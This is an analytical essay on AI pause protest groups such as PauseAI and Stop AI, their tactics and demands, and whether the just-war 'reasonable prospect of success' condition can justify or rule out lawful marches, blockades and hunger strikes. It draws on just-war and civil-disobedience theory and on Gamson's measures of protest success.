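# Low odds of success and the justification of AI protest

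## AI pause groups and the just-war test of success

AI pause groups campaign for a temporary or permanent stop to the development of more powerful artificial intelligence. They usually target "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and the few companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many members fear that one of these companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that outperforms people at nearly all mental work, before anyone knows how to control it, and that this could lead to human extinction. The groups are young and small, and at least one admits in writing that its methods may not work.

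Just-war theory, a long tradition in philosophy and theology, sets out when war is permissible and how armies may fight. It includes a rule against fighting without a reasonable chance of success. If it is wrong to start a war one will probably lose, it might also be wrong to start a protest that will probably fail. To judge such a protest, one needs to know who the protesters are and where the rule comes from.

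### The groups

PauseAI is the oldest of these groups. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, traces the group's name to that letter and notes that the institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI has since become a federation, in which a small paid team under Maxime Fournes runs the international organisation and national chapters in more than fifteen countries plan their own work under shared rules. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation despite the name.

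PauseAI and Elmore's group both keep to the law. PauseAI's code of conduct requires protesters to avoid violence, including verbal aggression, and to obey local and national laws. Elmore's group also rules out civil disobedience, which is deliberate, principled lawbreaking meant to change a law, policy or practice. Accounts differ on whether civil disobedience must be public and non-violent. A narrow account includes someone who sits in a doorway and waits for the police but excludes a secret saboteur, whom a broader account may include.

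Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, founded Stop AI in 2024. *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, from the AI policy newsletter Transformer, cites PauseAI's explanation that they split because its leaders would not let the two men carry out illegal direct action. Elmore told Goldman more bluntly, "I kicked them out." In an undated proposal, Stop AI describes itself as a non-violent civil resistance organisation, asks governments for a permanent ban on AGI, and endorses barricading the entrances of AI companies. It concedes that peaceful civil disobedience "may not work either", but thinks it is worth trying.

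The burdens of protest have fallen on particular people. In February 2025, three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, were arrested after blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. That September, he began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. In *Inside the AI resistance*, Morgan (2026) describes him alone there with a folding chair and a chalkboard. In December, he was jailed for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay off OpenAI's premises.

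By then, Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which Goldman reports he suggested abandoning non-violence. Stop AI warned the authorities and the AI companies. It says it removed both founders in 2025, and five co-leaders now run it with a declared commitment to non-violence.

Violence came up again in April 2026, when someone tried to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted on PauseAI's public chat server and, months earlier, had asked on Stop AI's forum whether talk of violence would get him banned, and was told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher critical of both, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology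 extremism, warned against lumping groups that want regulation or a pause together with people who want to destroy technology by force. These views are compatible, since a group can sincerely forbid violence and still influence people at its edges. A careful judge of its protests would count that influence if it could be measured.

Stop the AI Race is a looser campaign that assembles a coalition for each march. A Stop the AI Race event page traces its main demand, a conditional pause by all the leading companies, to a protest at Google DeepMind in September 2025. In *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, the campaign's organiser, Michaël Trazzi (2026), announced marches in San Francisco for March, July and September 2026, with thirteen groups taking part in the second. In his announcements, he lists meeting points, routes and speakers, and asks nobody to break the law.

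Pull the Plug appeared in Britain at the end of 2025. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former story editor for films, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion. It is only loosely a pause group, since it wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how AI develops. In February 2026 it and PauseAI organised a march past the London offices of several AI companies. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* describes a procession that briefly held up traffic near King's Cross, and a crowd whose worries ranged from extinction to data centres to illustrators' livelihoods. The article reports no position from Pull the Plug on lawbreaking, and Lurken's past in Extinction Rebellion does not establish what the new group would accept.

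Irreplaceable, a newer campaign that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions launched in August 2026, held a walkout across 50 American cities and campuses that October. The walkout drew about two dozen people outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). PauseAI UK's march to Downing Street in November drew a larger crowd, which A News put at "hundreds" in *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026).

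The gap in money is even starker. PauseAI spent less than $600,000 in total from its founding to the middle of 2026. Around then, Beijing was reportedly preparing a $295 billion plan for a network of data centres, where developers train and run AI. That is nearly half a million times what PauseAI had spent in three years, and a worldwide pause would have to bind the Chinese project as well as the American companies whose offices the marchers visit.

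### The success condition and its history

Just-war theory lies between pacifism, which forbids all war, and "realism", which holds that morality has no place in war. In *Just War*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan lists six commonly recognised conditions for resorting to war. There must be a just cause, a goal weighty enough to justify what war involves, which on the current orthodox view means defence against aggression. A competent authority must make the decision. The war must aim at the just cause rather than use it as a pretext (right intention). War must be the last resort or, as McMahan prefers to put it, necessary, meaning that no less harmful act would achieve the same aim. It must be proportionate, meaning that the harm is not excessive relative to the expected good. Finally, there must be a reasonable hope of success in achieving the just cause.

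That last item is the success condition. In a general form that could apply beyond war, it requires that a harmful or risky act have a reasonable chance of achieving its aim before it can be justified. On the standard account, all six conditions are necessary, so a war that fails even one is impermissible. Further rules cover conduct during a war, but they matter less here because the success condition concerns the decision to start one.

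The success test is newer than its place on the list of just-war conditions suggests. Thomas Aquinas, whose thirteenth-century summary shaped most later writing on the subject, named only three conditions: legitimate authority, just cause and right intention. Braun argues in *Just War and Likelihood of Success* that Aquinas treated a war's prospects as part of right intention, since a ruler who aims at a just peace has to consider whether the war can bring one about. Even so, Aquinas did not list success as a separate condition that could rule out a war on its own.

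Francisco Suárez, a Spanish theologian born in the sixteenth century, is the usual source for treating success as a separate condition. An essay in the online journal Public Discourse says he required a sovereign to be "morally certain of victory" before going to war, to avoid bringing his state greater losses than gains. Moral certainty is enough confidence to act on, though short of proof. That is still a very high bar, and Suárez seems not to have held rulers to it. The same essay reports him as saying that such certainty is impossible to attain and therefore not essential. He may well have been passing on the strict requirement as an opinion in order to soften it. Citing him as an authority for the view that only likely winners may fight would therefore be a mistake.

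The Catechism of the Catholic Church gives the condition its best-known modern form. Paragraph 2309 lists the conditions that must all hold at once before a country may defend itself by military force. The aggressor's damage must be lasting, grave and certain, and every other means of ending it must have proved impractical or ineffective. There must also be "serious prospects of success", and the use of arms must not produce evils graver than the one it removes. The paragraph leaves the assessment to the prudential judgement of those responsible for the common good, in other words governments.

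Charles Guthrie, a British field marshal, and Michael Quinlan, a senior civil servant, worded the condition differently in 2007. In the passage Braun quotes, they say a national leader may not enter or prolong a war without a reasonable likelihood that the people will end up better off than if the leader had refused combat and used other means.

None of these wordings contains a number, and they set different kinds of test. A country with a one-in-ten chance of repelling an invader plainly fails the test of moral certainty, but two honest readers of the Catechism could disagree about whether it has "serious prospects". Guthrie and Quinlan's wording compares two futures, so applying it also requires knowing what surrender would bring. A one-in-ten chance of escaping massacre might pass their test where the same chance of keeping a disputed customs post would not. So a critic who says that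 a protest "has no reasonable chance" has not yet specified either its chance of success or the minimum chance required.

Estimates of the chance of success can also be badly wrong. After Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, Ukraine's ambassador in Berlin said that the German finance minister had told him, "You have a few hours." American officials speaking anonymously expected Kyiv to fall within a few days. President Zelensky and his commanders judged that they could blunt the invasion, and by the war's third year they had fought Russia to a stalemate in the east. If the success condition had been applied strictly, using the estimates then current in Western capitals, Ukraine's self-defence would have counted as unjust in its first week.

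Partly for this reason, some writers keep the success condition but give it less weight. The historian James Turner Johnson, on whom Braun draws, puts authority, cause and intention first and treats proportionality, success and last resort as secondary, prudential tests. On his view, poor prospects make a war harder to justify but do not rule it out. Braun adds that they should weigh least when a community is fighting for survival and most in what he calls, after the American diplomat Richard Haass, wars of choice. Applied to protest, this view would allow other considerations to outweigh low odds of success, whereas the standard list would not, because it makes the success test a necessary condition.

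### The puzzle

Suárez saw a problem with a strict reading of the test. If rulers had to be sure of winning, "a weaker sovereign could never declare war upon a stronger." The problem is worse when the test is applied to protest.

If the success condition is necessary for justified protest, it gives moral protection to companies that are hard to beat. Suppose two companies are running the same reckless project. A few dozen determined people might stop the first, which has a hundred employees and a nervous bank, but they have almost no hope of stopping the second, which has vast reserves, political allies and a good legal department. Under the condition, they may oppose the small company but not the large one, although both are doing the same wrong and the large one will probably do more harm. The large company could even increase its protection by hiring lobbyists, because each one lowers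 the protesters' odds.

AI is a particularly hard case for a test that permits protest only when it has a reasonable chance of success. Pause groups say the danger grows as developers gather more money and computing power, and those resources also make the developers harder to stop, so protest would become harder to justify as the threat grew. Applying the test could also reduce the chance of success, because turnout will be low if everyone who accepts the test stays at home expecting too few people to march.

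This argument has gone wrong somewhere, but it is not obvious where. The success condition may be false even for war, or true of war but irrelevant to protest. It may apply to protest, but critics may have set the bar for success too high or underestimated the odds. Or a protest might have a justification that does not depend on winning. Rejecting the condition altogether would remove a protection against harm and sacrifice that achieve nothing.

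The puzzle matters only if the cause is just. This section therefore assumes, for argument's sake, that the pause groups are right and companies racing to build more powerful AI are imposing a grave and wrongful risk on everyone else. Many people reject this. Some think the extinction scenarios are far-fetched. Others accept some risk but think a pause would forfeit too many benefits or hand the lead to a less careful rival. Weiss-Blatt, whose newsletter is called *AI Panic*, regards the alarm itself as the danger. If any of these critics is right, a pause protest may be mistaken for reasons unrelated to its odds of success.

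Comparing AI protest to war needs more support than a shared vocabulary of campaigns and victories. The conditions for a just war are strict because war kills people, often people who bear little blame for it. Most AI protest is lawful and uses no force. Stop AI's blockades come closest to force, but they are still far from an invasion. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* describes blocking entrances until the company stops causing increasing harms, though it also describes the blockades as a signal to the public that ordinary people can act. The Catechism also addresses governments, which can send other people to die, while the people who marched in London were private citizens acting for themselves. A rule written for governments does not bind them without further argument.

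## Does the success test apply to a protest?

A rule written for governments could also apply to private citizens if the reasons for it apply to them. Some philosophers defend the success condition on the grounds that a losing war kills people and that leaders put those people in danger. Others think the condition is only part of proportionality, the rule against excessive harm. How far it applies to a march or a sit-in depends on which view one accepts.

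### Who pays for a losing war

In *Against the Odds*, Gerald Lang (2024) imagines a powerful state invading a small and peaceful neighbour. He takes a "reasonable" prospect of success to mean one that is not very low, so under this condition the neighbour should not fight if it has almost no chance. He admits that this sounds ugly: "The bigger the bully, the less morally acceptable it is to resist him." Most people would cheer a weak man who stood up to an attacker when cornered.

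But Lang thinks the cornered man is a poor model for a state at war, because the man risks only himself. Soldiers fight under orders, and a government that sends them into near-certain defeat sacrifices their lives for no one's benefit. Civilians die too, probably in greater numbers when the defence is hopeless and the invader has no scruples. The fighting may also destroy the infrastructure and cultural heritage that the community would need in order to recover.

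Protest organisers cannot conscript or command anyone, and a marcher can go home when she likes. They are more like an army when they recruit for something dangerous, because a frightened nineteen-year-old may trust their account of the consequences of an arrest and what it will achieve. Lang says that whether a state may fight can depend partly on popular support, as long as citizens have adequate information about the odds. The same standard suits a protest group. Stop AI's written admission that its methods may not work helps it meet this standard, since a volunteer who has read it knows what she is joining. An organiser who promises victory to recruit people for a blockade is misleading them into risking their liberty.

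The point about civilians applies better to protests. A receptionist who cannot reach her desk, or a driver stuck behind a sit-in, bears a burden that somebody else chose for her. That burden is tiny compared with a bombardment, so a protester should not need such high odds of success, but it still needs a justification.

Personal self-defence is usually thought to be permissible even when it will probably fail, whereas war is thought to require a reasonable prospect of success. Uniacke (2014), in *Self-Defence, Just War, and a Reasonable Prospect of Success*, defends this difference. She traces the success condition to assumptions about political authority and responsibility that do not apply to a person defending herself, and she complains that contemporary theorists tend to treat the two kinds of conflict as differing only in degree. If she is right, the condition applies to people who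 make decisions on behalf of a political community, but not to a woman fighting off a mugger.

Helen Frowe, who applies the same moral standards to individuals and to armies, is stricter. Neilsen (2023) reports in *Revising, or Rejecting, 'Reasonable Prospect of Success' in Just Wars* that, for Frowe, even an individual acts wrongly if her self-defence is likely to be futile and exposes bystanders to significant harm. If the woman can defend herself only by firing a gun across a crowded railway platform at a man she will almost certainly miss, her low chance of success becomes a serious objection, because she could hit someone in the crowd. Authority may matter largely because it is the most common way for one person's decision to endanger many others.

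Pause groups fall between a government and a woman on her own. They claim to act for everybody, but the public has not appointed them. The entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that authorisation matters because a government that goes to war uses the whole community's resources and name and exposes it to risk. A protest group that claims to speak for humanity also uses the community's name, but it can use very little of anyone else's money and expose others to very little risk. It is responsible for the people its actions endanger, and a lawful march endangers hardly anyone.

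It also matters whether the people who would be harmed by resisting are the people already in danger. Yuchun Kuo, a political scientist, argues that a state may fight a war it will probably lose if the enemy means to massacre its people even after they surrender, because surrender would then bring harm as bad as the war or worse. He says the same of an enemy that will pick its victims at random. If the enemy means to kill only one particular group, he thinks the state as a whole should not fight, although members of that group may defend themselves.

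If advanced AI threatens everyone, as the pause groups believe, then the driver stuck behind the sit-in is one of the people the protesters want to protect. That weakens her complaint, but it does not mean she agreed to the delay. If the sit-in barely improves her safety, she has lost her morning for little benefit.

### Ukraine and the case for a weaker condition

Ukraine in 2022 has become the standard example for people who want to weaken the condition. Forecasters expected Kyiv to fall within days, and foreign leaders offered to help President Zelensky leave the country. He replied, in the words Neilsen quotes, "I need ammunition, not a ride." She points out that Ukraine's prospects improved after it began to fight. Western governments that had doubted it would resist sent weapons once they saw that it did. If the Ukrainian government had surrendered because of the first forecasts, it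 would have made them come true.

James Turner Johnson, the historian who ranks success among the secondary tests, accepts that critics may say a war with a just cause will probably fail and may do more harm than good. But he says they misuse the criteria when they conclude that poor prospects remove all moral justification.

*Just War and Likelihood of Success* adds a reason based on a government's duty to put its own political community first. Braun finds it hard to reconcile that duty with surrendering simply because the attacker is stronger. His example of a war of choice, where the chance of success matters most, is the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

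The philosopher Brian Orend warns that a weaker state assessing its chances should take great care to avoid "rewarding aggression", and he notes that weaker sides have often won wars that looked lost. But he still thinks victims should consider their odds of success. Neilsen quotes him as saying that this is the least they owe themselves.

Neilsen doubts that this middle position is stable. She asks why the condition should stay on the list if a weighty enough cause can always override it. She considers widening "success" to include a stalemate or a weakened enemy, and then considers dropping the condition altogether. She also argues that Ukrainian civilians are more than bystanders, because the army fights on their behalf and many of them volunteered to join it. She suggests that whether to resist against the odds may be their decision.

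Even so, she still objects to senseless slaughter, such as the Battle of the Nek at Gallipoli in the First World War, where commanders sent wave after wave of Australian soldiers to their deaths. She suggests moving the success test to the rules for conduct within a war, but this brings back much of what she wanted to drop. The attack at the Nek was wrong because commanders spent other people's lives on something that could not work, which is very close to Lang's reason for having the condition.

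Ukraine is also weaker evidence against the condition than it first appears. If its true chances were far better than the forecasts, then Ukraine met the condition all along and the forecasters were wrong. Testing the condition requires a case in which the odds really are terrible, like that of the small state in Lang's example. Lang finds no objection in principle to Ukraine's resistance, but he thinks Zelensky's government faces hard decisions once expected casualties become great, because political independence cannot make up for every other loss. By March 2023, according to figures Neilsen cites, the war had caused 18,000 civilian casualties in Ukraine and killed up to 13,000 Ukrainian soldiers.

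Orend's worry applies almost unchanged to AI companies, since under a strict test they would benefit from hiring more lobbyists. Braun's distinction is harder to apply to protest. Richard Haass, from whom Braun takes it, says a war of necessity involves vital interests and no way to protect them except force. Pause groups can say that survival is a vital interest, but their members can also vote, sue, lobby and publish, however weak those means may be. So even if opposing the AI race is a necessity, blocking a particular entrance on a given day may still be a choice.

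### Success as part of proportionality

*Proportionality and Necessity* (2014), an essay on the philosopher Thomas Hurka's website, gives a simpler account of why bad odds matter. On this account, a war with little chance of achieving anything good will cause destruction out of proportion to its expected benefits, so the proportionality condition already rules it out and the success condition needs no separate place on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly calls the success condition a "surmountable hurdle on the way to proportionality". According to the entry, a war with a very low chance of victory may still be the best option available, and the success standard is irrelevant once the war is necessary and proportionate.

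The idea is easy to write down in a simplified form. Let *p* be the amount by which an action raises the chance of achieving its aim, *B* the value of achieving it, and *H* the harm the action does to other people. *Proportionality and Necessity* gives extra weight to harms that an act directly causes, so let *w* be a number greater than one. The action is proportionate if

*p* × *B* > *w* × *H*,

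which means that *p* must be greater than *w* × *H* / *B*. Suppose the aim is worth 1,000 units and directly caused harm counts double. A march that does 1 unit of harm then needs to raise the chance of success by more than 0.2 percentage points. A blockade that does 20 units of harm needs more than 4 points. If each would in fact add one point, the march passes and the blockade fails, although the two have exactly the same prospects.

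On this account, the chance of success that counts as "reasonable" rises with the harm the protest would do and falls as its aim becomes more valuable, so no single figure fits every case. This removes much of the puzzle about powerful wrongdoers, because stopping a large company is more valuable when it poses a larger danger.

It also seems to justify almost any harm when the aim is to prevent human extinction, because *B* is so large that even a tiny chance of success could outweigh the harm. Someone could use the same calculation to defend sabotage or worse.

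The necessity condition is one safeguard. *Proportionality and Necessity* treats it as a comparison, in which an option is permissible only if its balance of benefit and harm is better than that of every alternative. So a blockade that passes the formula on its own must also do better than a march, a lawsuit or a year of lobbying, each of which also has some small chance of preventing extinction and usually does less harm. An enormous *B* cannot favour the blockade by itself, because it is the same for every option. If the blockade had a better chance of success, however, the stakes would magnify its advantage, so a judge has good reason to ask for evidence that its chance is better.

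*Proportionality and Necessity* also limits which benefits count. A war does not become proportionate because it lifts the economy out of recession or because bored soldiers enjoy the fighting. By the same reasoning, the friendships people make at a sit-in do not help justify the burden it places on the receptionist outside the door. New recruits count only to the extent that they help bring about a pause.

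Proportionality also makes the disagreement between Uniacke and Frowe matter less in practice. Even if Uniacke is right that private people do not have to meet a separate success condition, a private person who harms others still has to show that the expected good outweighs the harm, and the expected good depends partly on her chance of success.

### Rawls and Pasternak on protest

The American philosopher John Rawls developed his account of civil disobedience for a nearly just democracy, and it covers only public, non-violent lawbreaking. The text, published as *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, sets three conditions. The injustice must be substantial and clear. The protesters must already have made ordinary appeals to the majority in good faith, without result. And if so many groups have an equally good case that their acting together would damage respect for law, the protesters may have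 to hold back.

Rawls does not include a reasonable chance of success among his conditions for justified civil disobedience. He considers prospects only after settling whether someone has the right to disobey, when he asks whether using that right would be "wise or prudent". In his view, people whose disobedience only provokes harsh retaliation from the majority may be acting within their rights, but unwisely.

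A blockade with low odds of success can be wrong, not just foolish as this view implies, if other people are harmed when it fails. If a legislature responds to a pause group's blockade with a harsher trespass law, that law will also bind the next tenants' union that wants to occupy a lobby. Rawls says his conditions still need some allowance for injury to innocent third parties, but he does not pursue the point.

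Rawls's first condition may be a bigger problem for pause groups than their low odds of success. He prefers to reserve disobedience for visible violations of equal liberty, such as denying a minority the vote. He would normally leave disputes about economic policy to the political process, because they depend on speculative beliefs and a mass of statistics. A dispute over what future AI systems will do looks more like one about economic policy, even if the pause groups' forecast is correct. The condition applies only to protest that breaks the law, so a lawful march doesn't have to meet it.

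In *Political Rioting*, the philosopher Avia Pasternak (2018) treats riots such as those over the police killing of Freddie Gray in Baltimore in 2015 as defensive harm, meaning harm done to stop or reduce a wrongful threat. She tests them by necessity, success and proportionality. Her success test is fairly modest, since a riot needs only a reasonable prospect of averting or at least easing the injustice that set it off. Carnes (2024) recounts in *Privileged Citizens and the Right to Riot* that she cites the American riots of the 1960s, which led to the Kerner Report and through it influenced federal aid to inner cities.

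Pasternak also held that only oppressed citizens may riot, because privileged citizens have other ways to seek change. Carnes replies by arguing that a method with no reasonable chance of working is not a real alternative, so a privileged citizen whose lawful options are all hopeless may join a riot too. A pause group could make the same argument by claiming that letters to legislators are hopeless, but it would then have to show that blockades are more likely to work. Carnes believes that privileged rioters would improve a riot's chances by winning over people like themselves, but he admits this is speculative.

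Pasternak developed her view in *No Justice, No Peace* (2025). She speaks of "protective" harm because rioters usually respond to slow, structural wrongs instead of an immediate attack. Each protester must apply the tests of effectiveness, necessity and proportionality twice, when deciding whether to take part and again when choosing what to do there. She does not expect protesters to make complex calculations in the middle of a riot, but they must act on the facts they know or should have known, given their abilities and access to information.

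Chong-Ming Lim, in a *Book Review* of it, doubts that they can do even this. Someone who starts a riot cannot know how many will join. If too few do, the riot will achieve nothing, and if too many do, or the wrong people, the harm may be excessive, so a conscientious person would have to stay at home. Lim expects Pasternak to reply that her standard depends only on what protesters could reasonably know. He answers that nearly every rioter would meet a standard that easy, so it would no longer separate permissible riots from criminal ones.

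This objection is much weaker against pause groups, which plan their actions, announce routes and times, and can limit who takes part in the risky ones. These practices make turnout and disruption easier to estimate, so the groups have less excuse for failing to anticipate them. A judge can reasonably expect more foresight from a group that has spent six weeks planning a blockade than from a crowd that gathered overnight after a killing.

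In *Three Readings of Violent Protests*, Pasternak (2026) concedes that violent protest may hardly ever pass her tests in liberal democracies. She cites Erica Chenoweth's finding that non-violent campaigns are significantly more effective at changing regimes, and Omar Wasow's argument that images of violent and disorderly protesters against racial oppression tend to push white American voters towards "law and order" policies. She still thinks that protective harm is the right way to understand such protests and that the dispute about their effects is unsettled.

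Her tests concern harm, so they apply to a pause protest to the extent that it hurts, obstructs or endangers someone. They barely apply to a few hundred people walking down a pavement with signs.

### A working rule

One way to judge an AI protest is to give the success condition more weight as more of the protest's burdens fall on people who did not agree to bear them. This means listing all the burdens the protest will create and setting aside those that informed adults have freely accepted for themselves. The protest's chances of success must then be good enough to justify the remaining burdens.

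Part of the remainder may count for less. If a company is wrongfully endangering the public, as the pause groups claim, its executives have a weak complaint about a lost working day. Pasternak would spread responsibility much further. As Lim describes her book, she argues that police officers and most ordinary citizens share liability for a state's injustice because they take part in the state's workings, although citizens are liable only to damage to their property and finances. That idea is hard to extend to everyone who works in an AI company's building, convenient as this would be for protesters, because it isn't clear what a night cleaner has done to deserve losing a shift.

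Suppose 200 people each give three hours to a lawful march, and the march delays 300 drivers by two minutes each. In total, the marchers give 600 hours and the drivers lose ten. The marchers need to justify only those ten hours to anyone outside the march, and democracies already accept such delays as part of free assembly. Even a very small chance of doing some good is enough to justify the delay, so a critic who says only that the march will not stop the AI race has given almost no reason against it.

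Now suppose 20 people sit in a doorway for three hours and keep 200 employees outside. The protesters spend 60 hours and the employees lose 600. The total is close to that of the march, but most of it falls on people who never agreed to it, and police and courts may spend many more hours on the arrests. So the blockade needs a much better chance of success than the march did, and the protesters' strength of feeling is not enough to show that it has one.

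The puzzle about strong companies partly remains. A blockade of a company that can easily absorb it is harder to justify than a blockade of one that might give way. But this is because of the claim held by the people the blockade shuts out, and the company cannot use their claim to condemn a march. Hiring another lobbyist does not give the company moral protection from protesters who place almost no burden on others.

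A hunger strike is the hardest case for the rule. Most of the harm falls on the striker, who has chosen to accept it, so under the rule low odds matter little even if she may die. Many people would still feel that a hopeless fast is a terrible mistake. Some of that feeling is consistent with the rule, because her children or parents did not agree to lose her, a doctor may have to watch her decline, and an admirer may copy her without understanding the danger. Her own agreement also counts for less if the group pressed her into it or misled her about the odds.

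Without all of that, she is a competent adult risking her own life for very little. Rawls's distinction between rights and wisdom applies better to her than to the blockade, because she may be acting unwisely without wronging anyone. Someone who believes people have moral duties to themselves will find this too lenient, and the working rule cannot settle that disagreement.

A protest can also harm other advocates of the same cause. A campaigner who has spent a year persuading a legislator to take AI risk seriously may lose the next meeting because strangers chained themselves to a door. She shares their goal but did not agree to their method. Rawls saw a version of this problem. He thought the public forum could handle only so much disobedience before people lost sight of what each group was trying to say, and he proposed that groups with good claims coordinate their actions. Wasow's finding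 about voters suggests how large the damage can be, although it concerns violence and disorder and may not extend to a quiet sit-in. Lawful protest can hurt allies too, for instance if a badly attended march persuades a minister that few people care.

Because of these harms, organisers need to estimate the chance of a setback as well as the chance of success. An action with a 1 per cent chance of bringing a pause forward by a year, and no risk of delaying it, brings the pause forward by about four days on average. If the action also has a 3 per cent chance of delaying the pause by a year, it delays the pause by about a week on average. Organisers will rarely know either probability well, and their allies may be better at judging the chance of a setback. Phoning those allies before the action would at least give them a chance to object.

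## What should count as success: a halt, a delay or a place on the agenda

Estimating a protest's chances requires knowing its goal. On 28 February 2026, more than 300 people marched through London to ask the chief executives of the leading AI companies to publicly back a pause. In its press release, PauseAI (2026) called this a first step towards binding international regulation, and described the march as the largest ever to focus specifically on AI. If the goal was turnout, the march succeeded that day. If it was binding international regulation, none had followed by November. The chief executives' response is harder to judge, because one of them later called for a slower pace but not for a pause.

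The groups have three kinds of goals. A halt is an enforced stop to the training of more powerful AI systems across the industry. A delay postpones more powerful systems without preventing them, either by slowing development or by stopping it at only some developers. Agenda-setting means getting the issue discussed and treated as a serious matter for decision, whether or not policy changes.

### What the groups have asked for

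PauseAI (2024) asks all members of the United Nations to sign a treaty and set up an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would have to approve large training runs. Countries would allow the training of general systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, only if somebody could guarantee their safety. If nobody ever could, the pause would never end. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* adds a second route to a pause, through the supply chain. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC needs, so PauseAI thinks that stopping any one of these companies would pause the whole industry.

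Besides a permanent ban, Stop AI wants governments to disband the companies devoted to building general-purpose AI and destroy every existing model at least as capable as GPT-4. Almost every widely used chatbot now runs on a model that capable.

Stop the AI Race began with a much smaller demand. For its march in March 2026, it asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to commit publicly to stop developing frontier models if every other lab in the world credibly did the same, with independent auditors checking (Stop The AI Race, 2026). Robin Sloan, who joined a march, says he would have stayed away from a protest against AI in general, but he liked this one because it had a real objective that somebody could conceivably meet.

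By September the campaign had expanded its demands. In *Michael Trazzi's quick takes*, Trazzi called on San Francisco's mayor and Board of Supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause in the city. According to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026), the marchers also wanted a global treaty and urged employees to leave the two companies.

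The slogan of Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* is "Freeze AI Now", which does not specify which systems to freeze or for how long. KQED reports that the protesters also wanted Congress to regulate AI.

| Demand | Kind of goal | What would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide treaty (PauseAI) | Halt | The treaty is in force wherever developers could train such systems, and inspectors find no forbidden training |
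| Permanent ban (Stop AI) | Halt | As above, with proof that companies have destroyed their existing models |
| Freeze (Irreplaceable) | Delay if only the United States adopts it, halt if it binds the whole industry | A law defines the freeze, and training stops under it |
| Enforced pause in San Francisco (Stop the AI Race, September) | Delay | Companies obey a city order and do not simply move the work elsewhere |
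| Conditional pledge (Stop the AI Race, from March) | Agenda-setting | Each named chief executive makes the pledge in public, including the part about auditors |
| Public support for a pause (PauseAI UK, February) | Agenda-setting | Each named chief executive states it in public |

The conditional pledge counts as agenda-setting because nobody has to stop training to make it. Two companies that each promise to stop if the other does can both keep their promises for ever without stopping, because each is waiting for the other. To turn the promises into a halt, they would need a common date and an inspector whom both trust. A single refusal, whether in China or in California, would also release everyone else from the pledge. Trazzi treats enforcement as a later step, saying in exchange4media's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) that once everyone agrees on the conditional pause, "we can enforce this."

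People on the same march may want different things. At PauseAI UK's march that November, A News reported placards reading "Just don't build AGI", which amounts to demanding a permanent ban. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reports that one marcher wanted an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until people could do it safely. Anyone judging the march's success should go by the organisers' published demand, since they chose it and used it to recruit.

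A hearing, a bill, or a minister who has to explain why the government will not act would be a better sign of agenda-setting than news coverage, which is not enough on its own.

### Acceptance and new advantages

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the American sociologist William Gamson offered a more exact way to score protest movements. He studied 53 groups that had challenged the powerful in the United States between 1800 and 1945, and measured two outcomes. A group gained acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a legitimate voice for the people it claimed to represent, for instance by consulting or negotiating with it. It gained new advantages if those people got at least some of what the group had sought for them.

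A group can win acceptance from its opponents without any substantive concessions, which Gamson called co-optation. It can also win some of its demands while its opponents continue to ignore it, which he called pre-emption. He called winning both acceptance and concessions a full response, and winning neither collapse.

Acceptance in his sense is about the group, so it differs from agenda-setting, which is about the issue. In a statement from the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind several state AI safety laws called on the leading developers to agree at once on a framework for pacing their work. Their call is good evidence that slowing AI has reached the political agenda, but it does not show that any developer accepts PauseAI as a negotiating partner.

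PauseAI has had some success with politicians. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe a conference at the European Parliament where Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with them but asked for more public support. But she was never an opponent, so her agreement is weak evidence of acceptance.

A movement that wants regulation risks being co-opted. In the discussion below *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, one reader passed on the worry that AI companies might set up a sham body to regulate themselves, win it a place in the official system, and use it to block everyone else's research. He compared it with the Interstate Commerce Commission, which was supposed to protect the American public from the railways but may have ended up helping them suppress competition. PauseAI replied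 that a clear demand and well-drafted policy would make such tampering easier to spot. Other readers thought that even captured regulation might be safer than an open race. By Gamson's measures, though, a pause group given a seat on that body would have gained acceptance but no new advantages, and it would be wrong to count the seat as a victory.

His second measure is harder to apply to AI. The groups he studied usually wanted something for an identifiable set of people, such as higher wages, and a historian could check whether they got it. A pause is meant to benefit everybody by preventing a disaster. Someone assessing it can check whether training has stopped but not whether stopping saved anyone, because a prevented disaster may leave nothing to observe.

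### Belgium in 1914

On 2 August 1914, Germany demanded free passage for its troops through Belgium. The Belgian chief of staff told the government that his army could not halt the Germans alone, but Belgium refused. Its resistance delayed the German army by two days. Germany controlled the country until the end of the war, during which Belgium suffered an estimated 30,000 casualties. In *Reconceiving the Reasonable Probability of Success Criterion*, McInerney says most commentators regard the decision to fight as permissible. Yet that decision fails the success condition if success means stopping the invasion.

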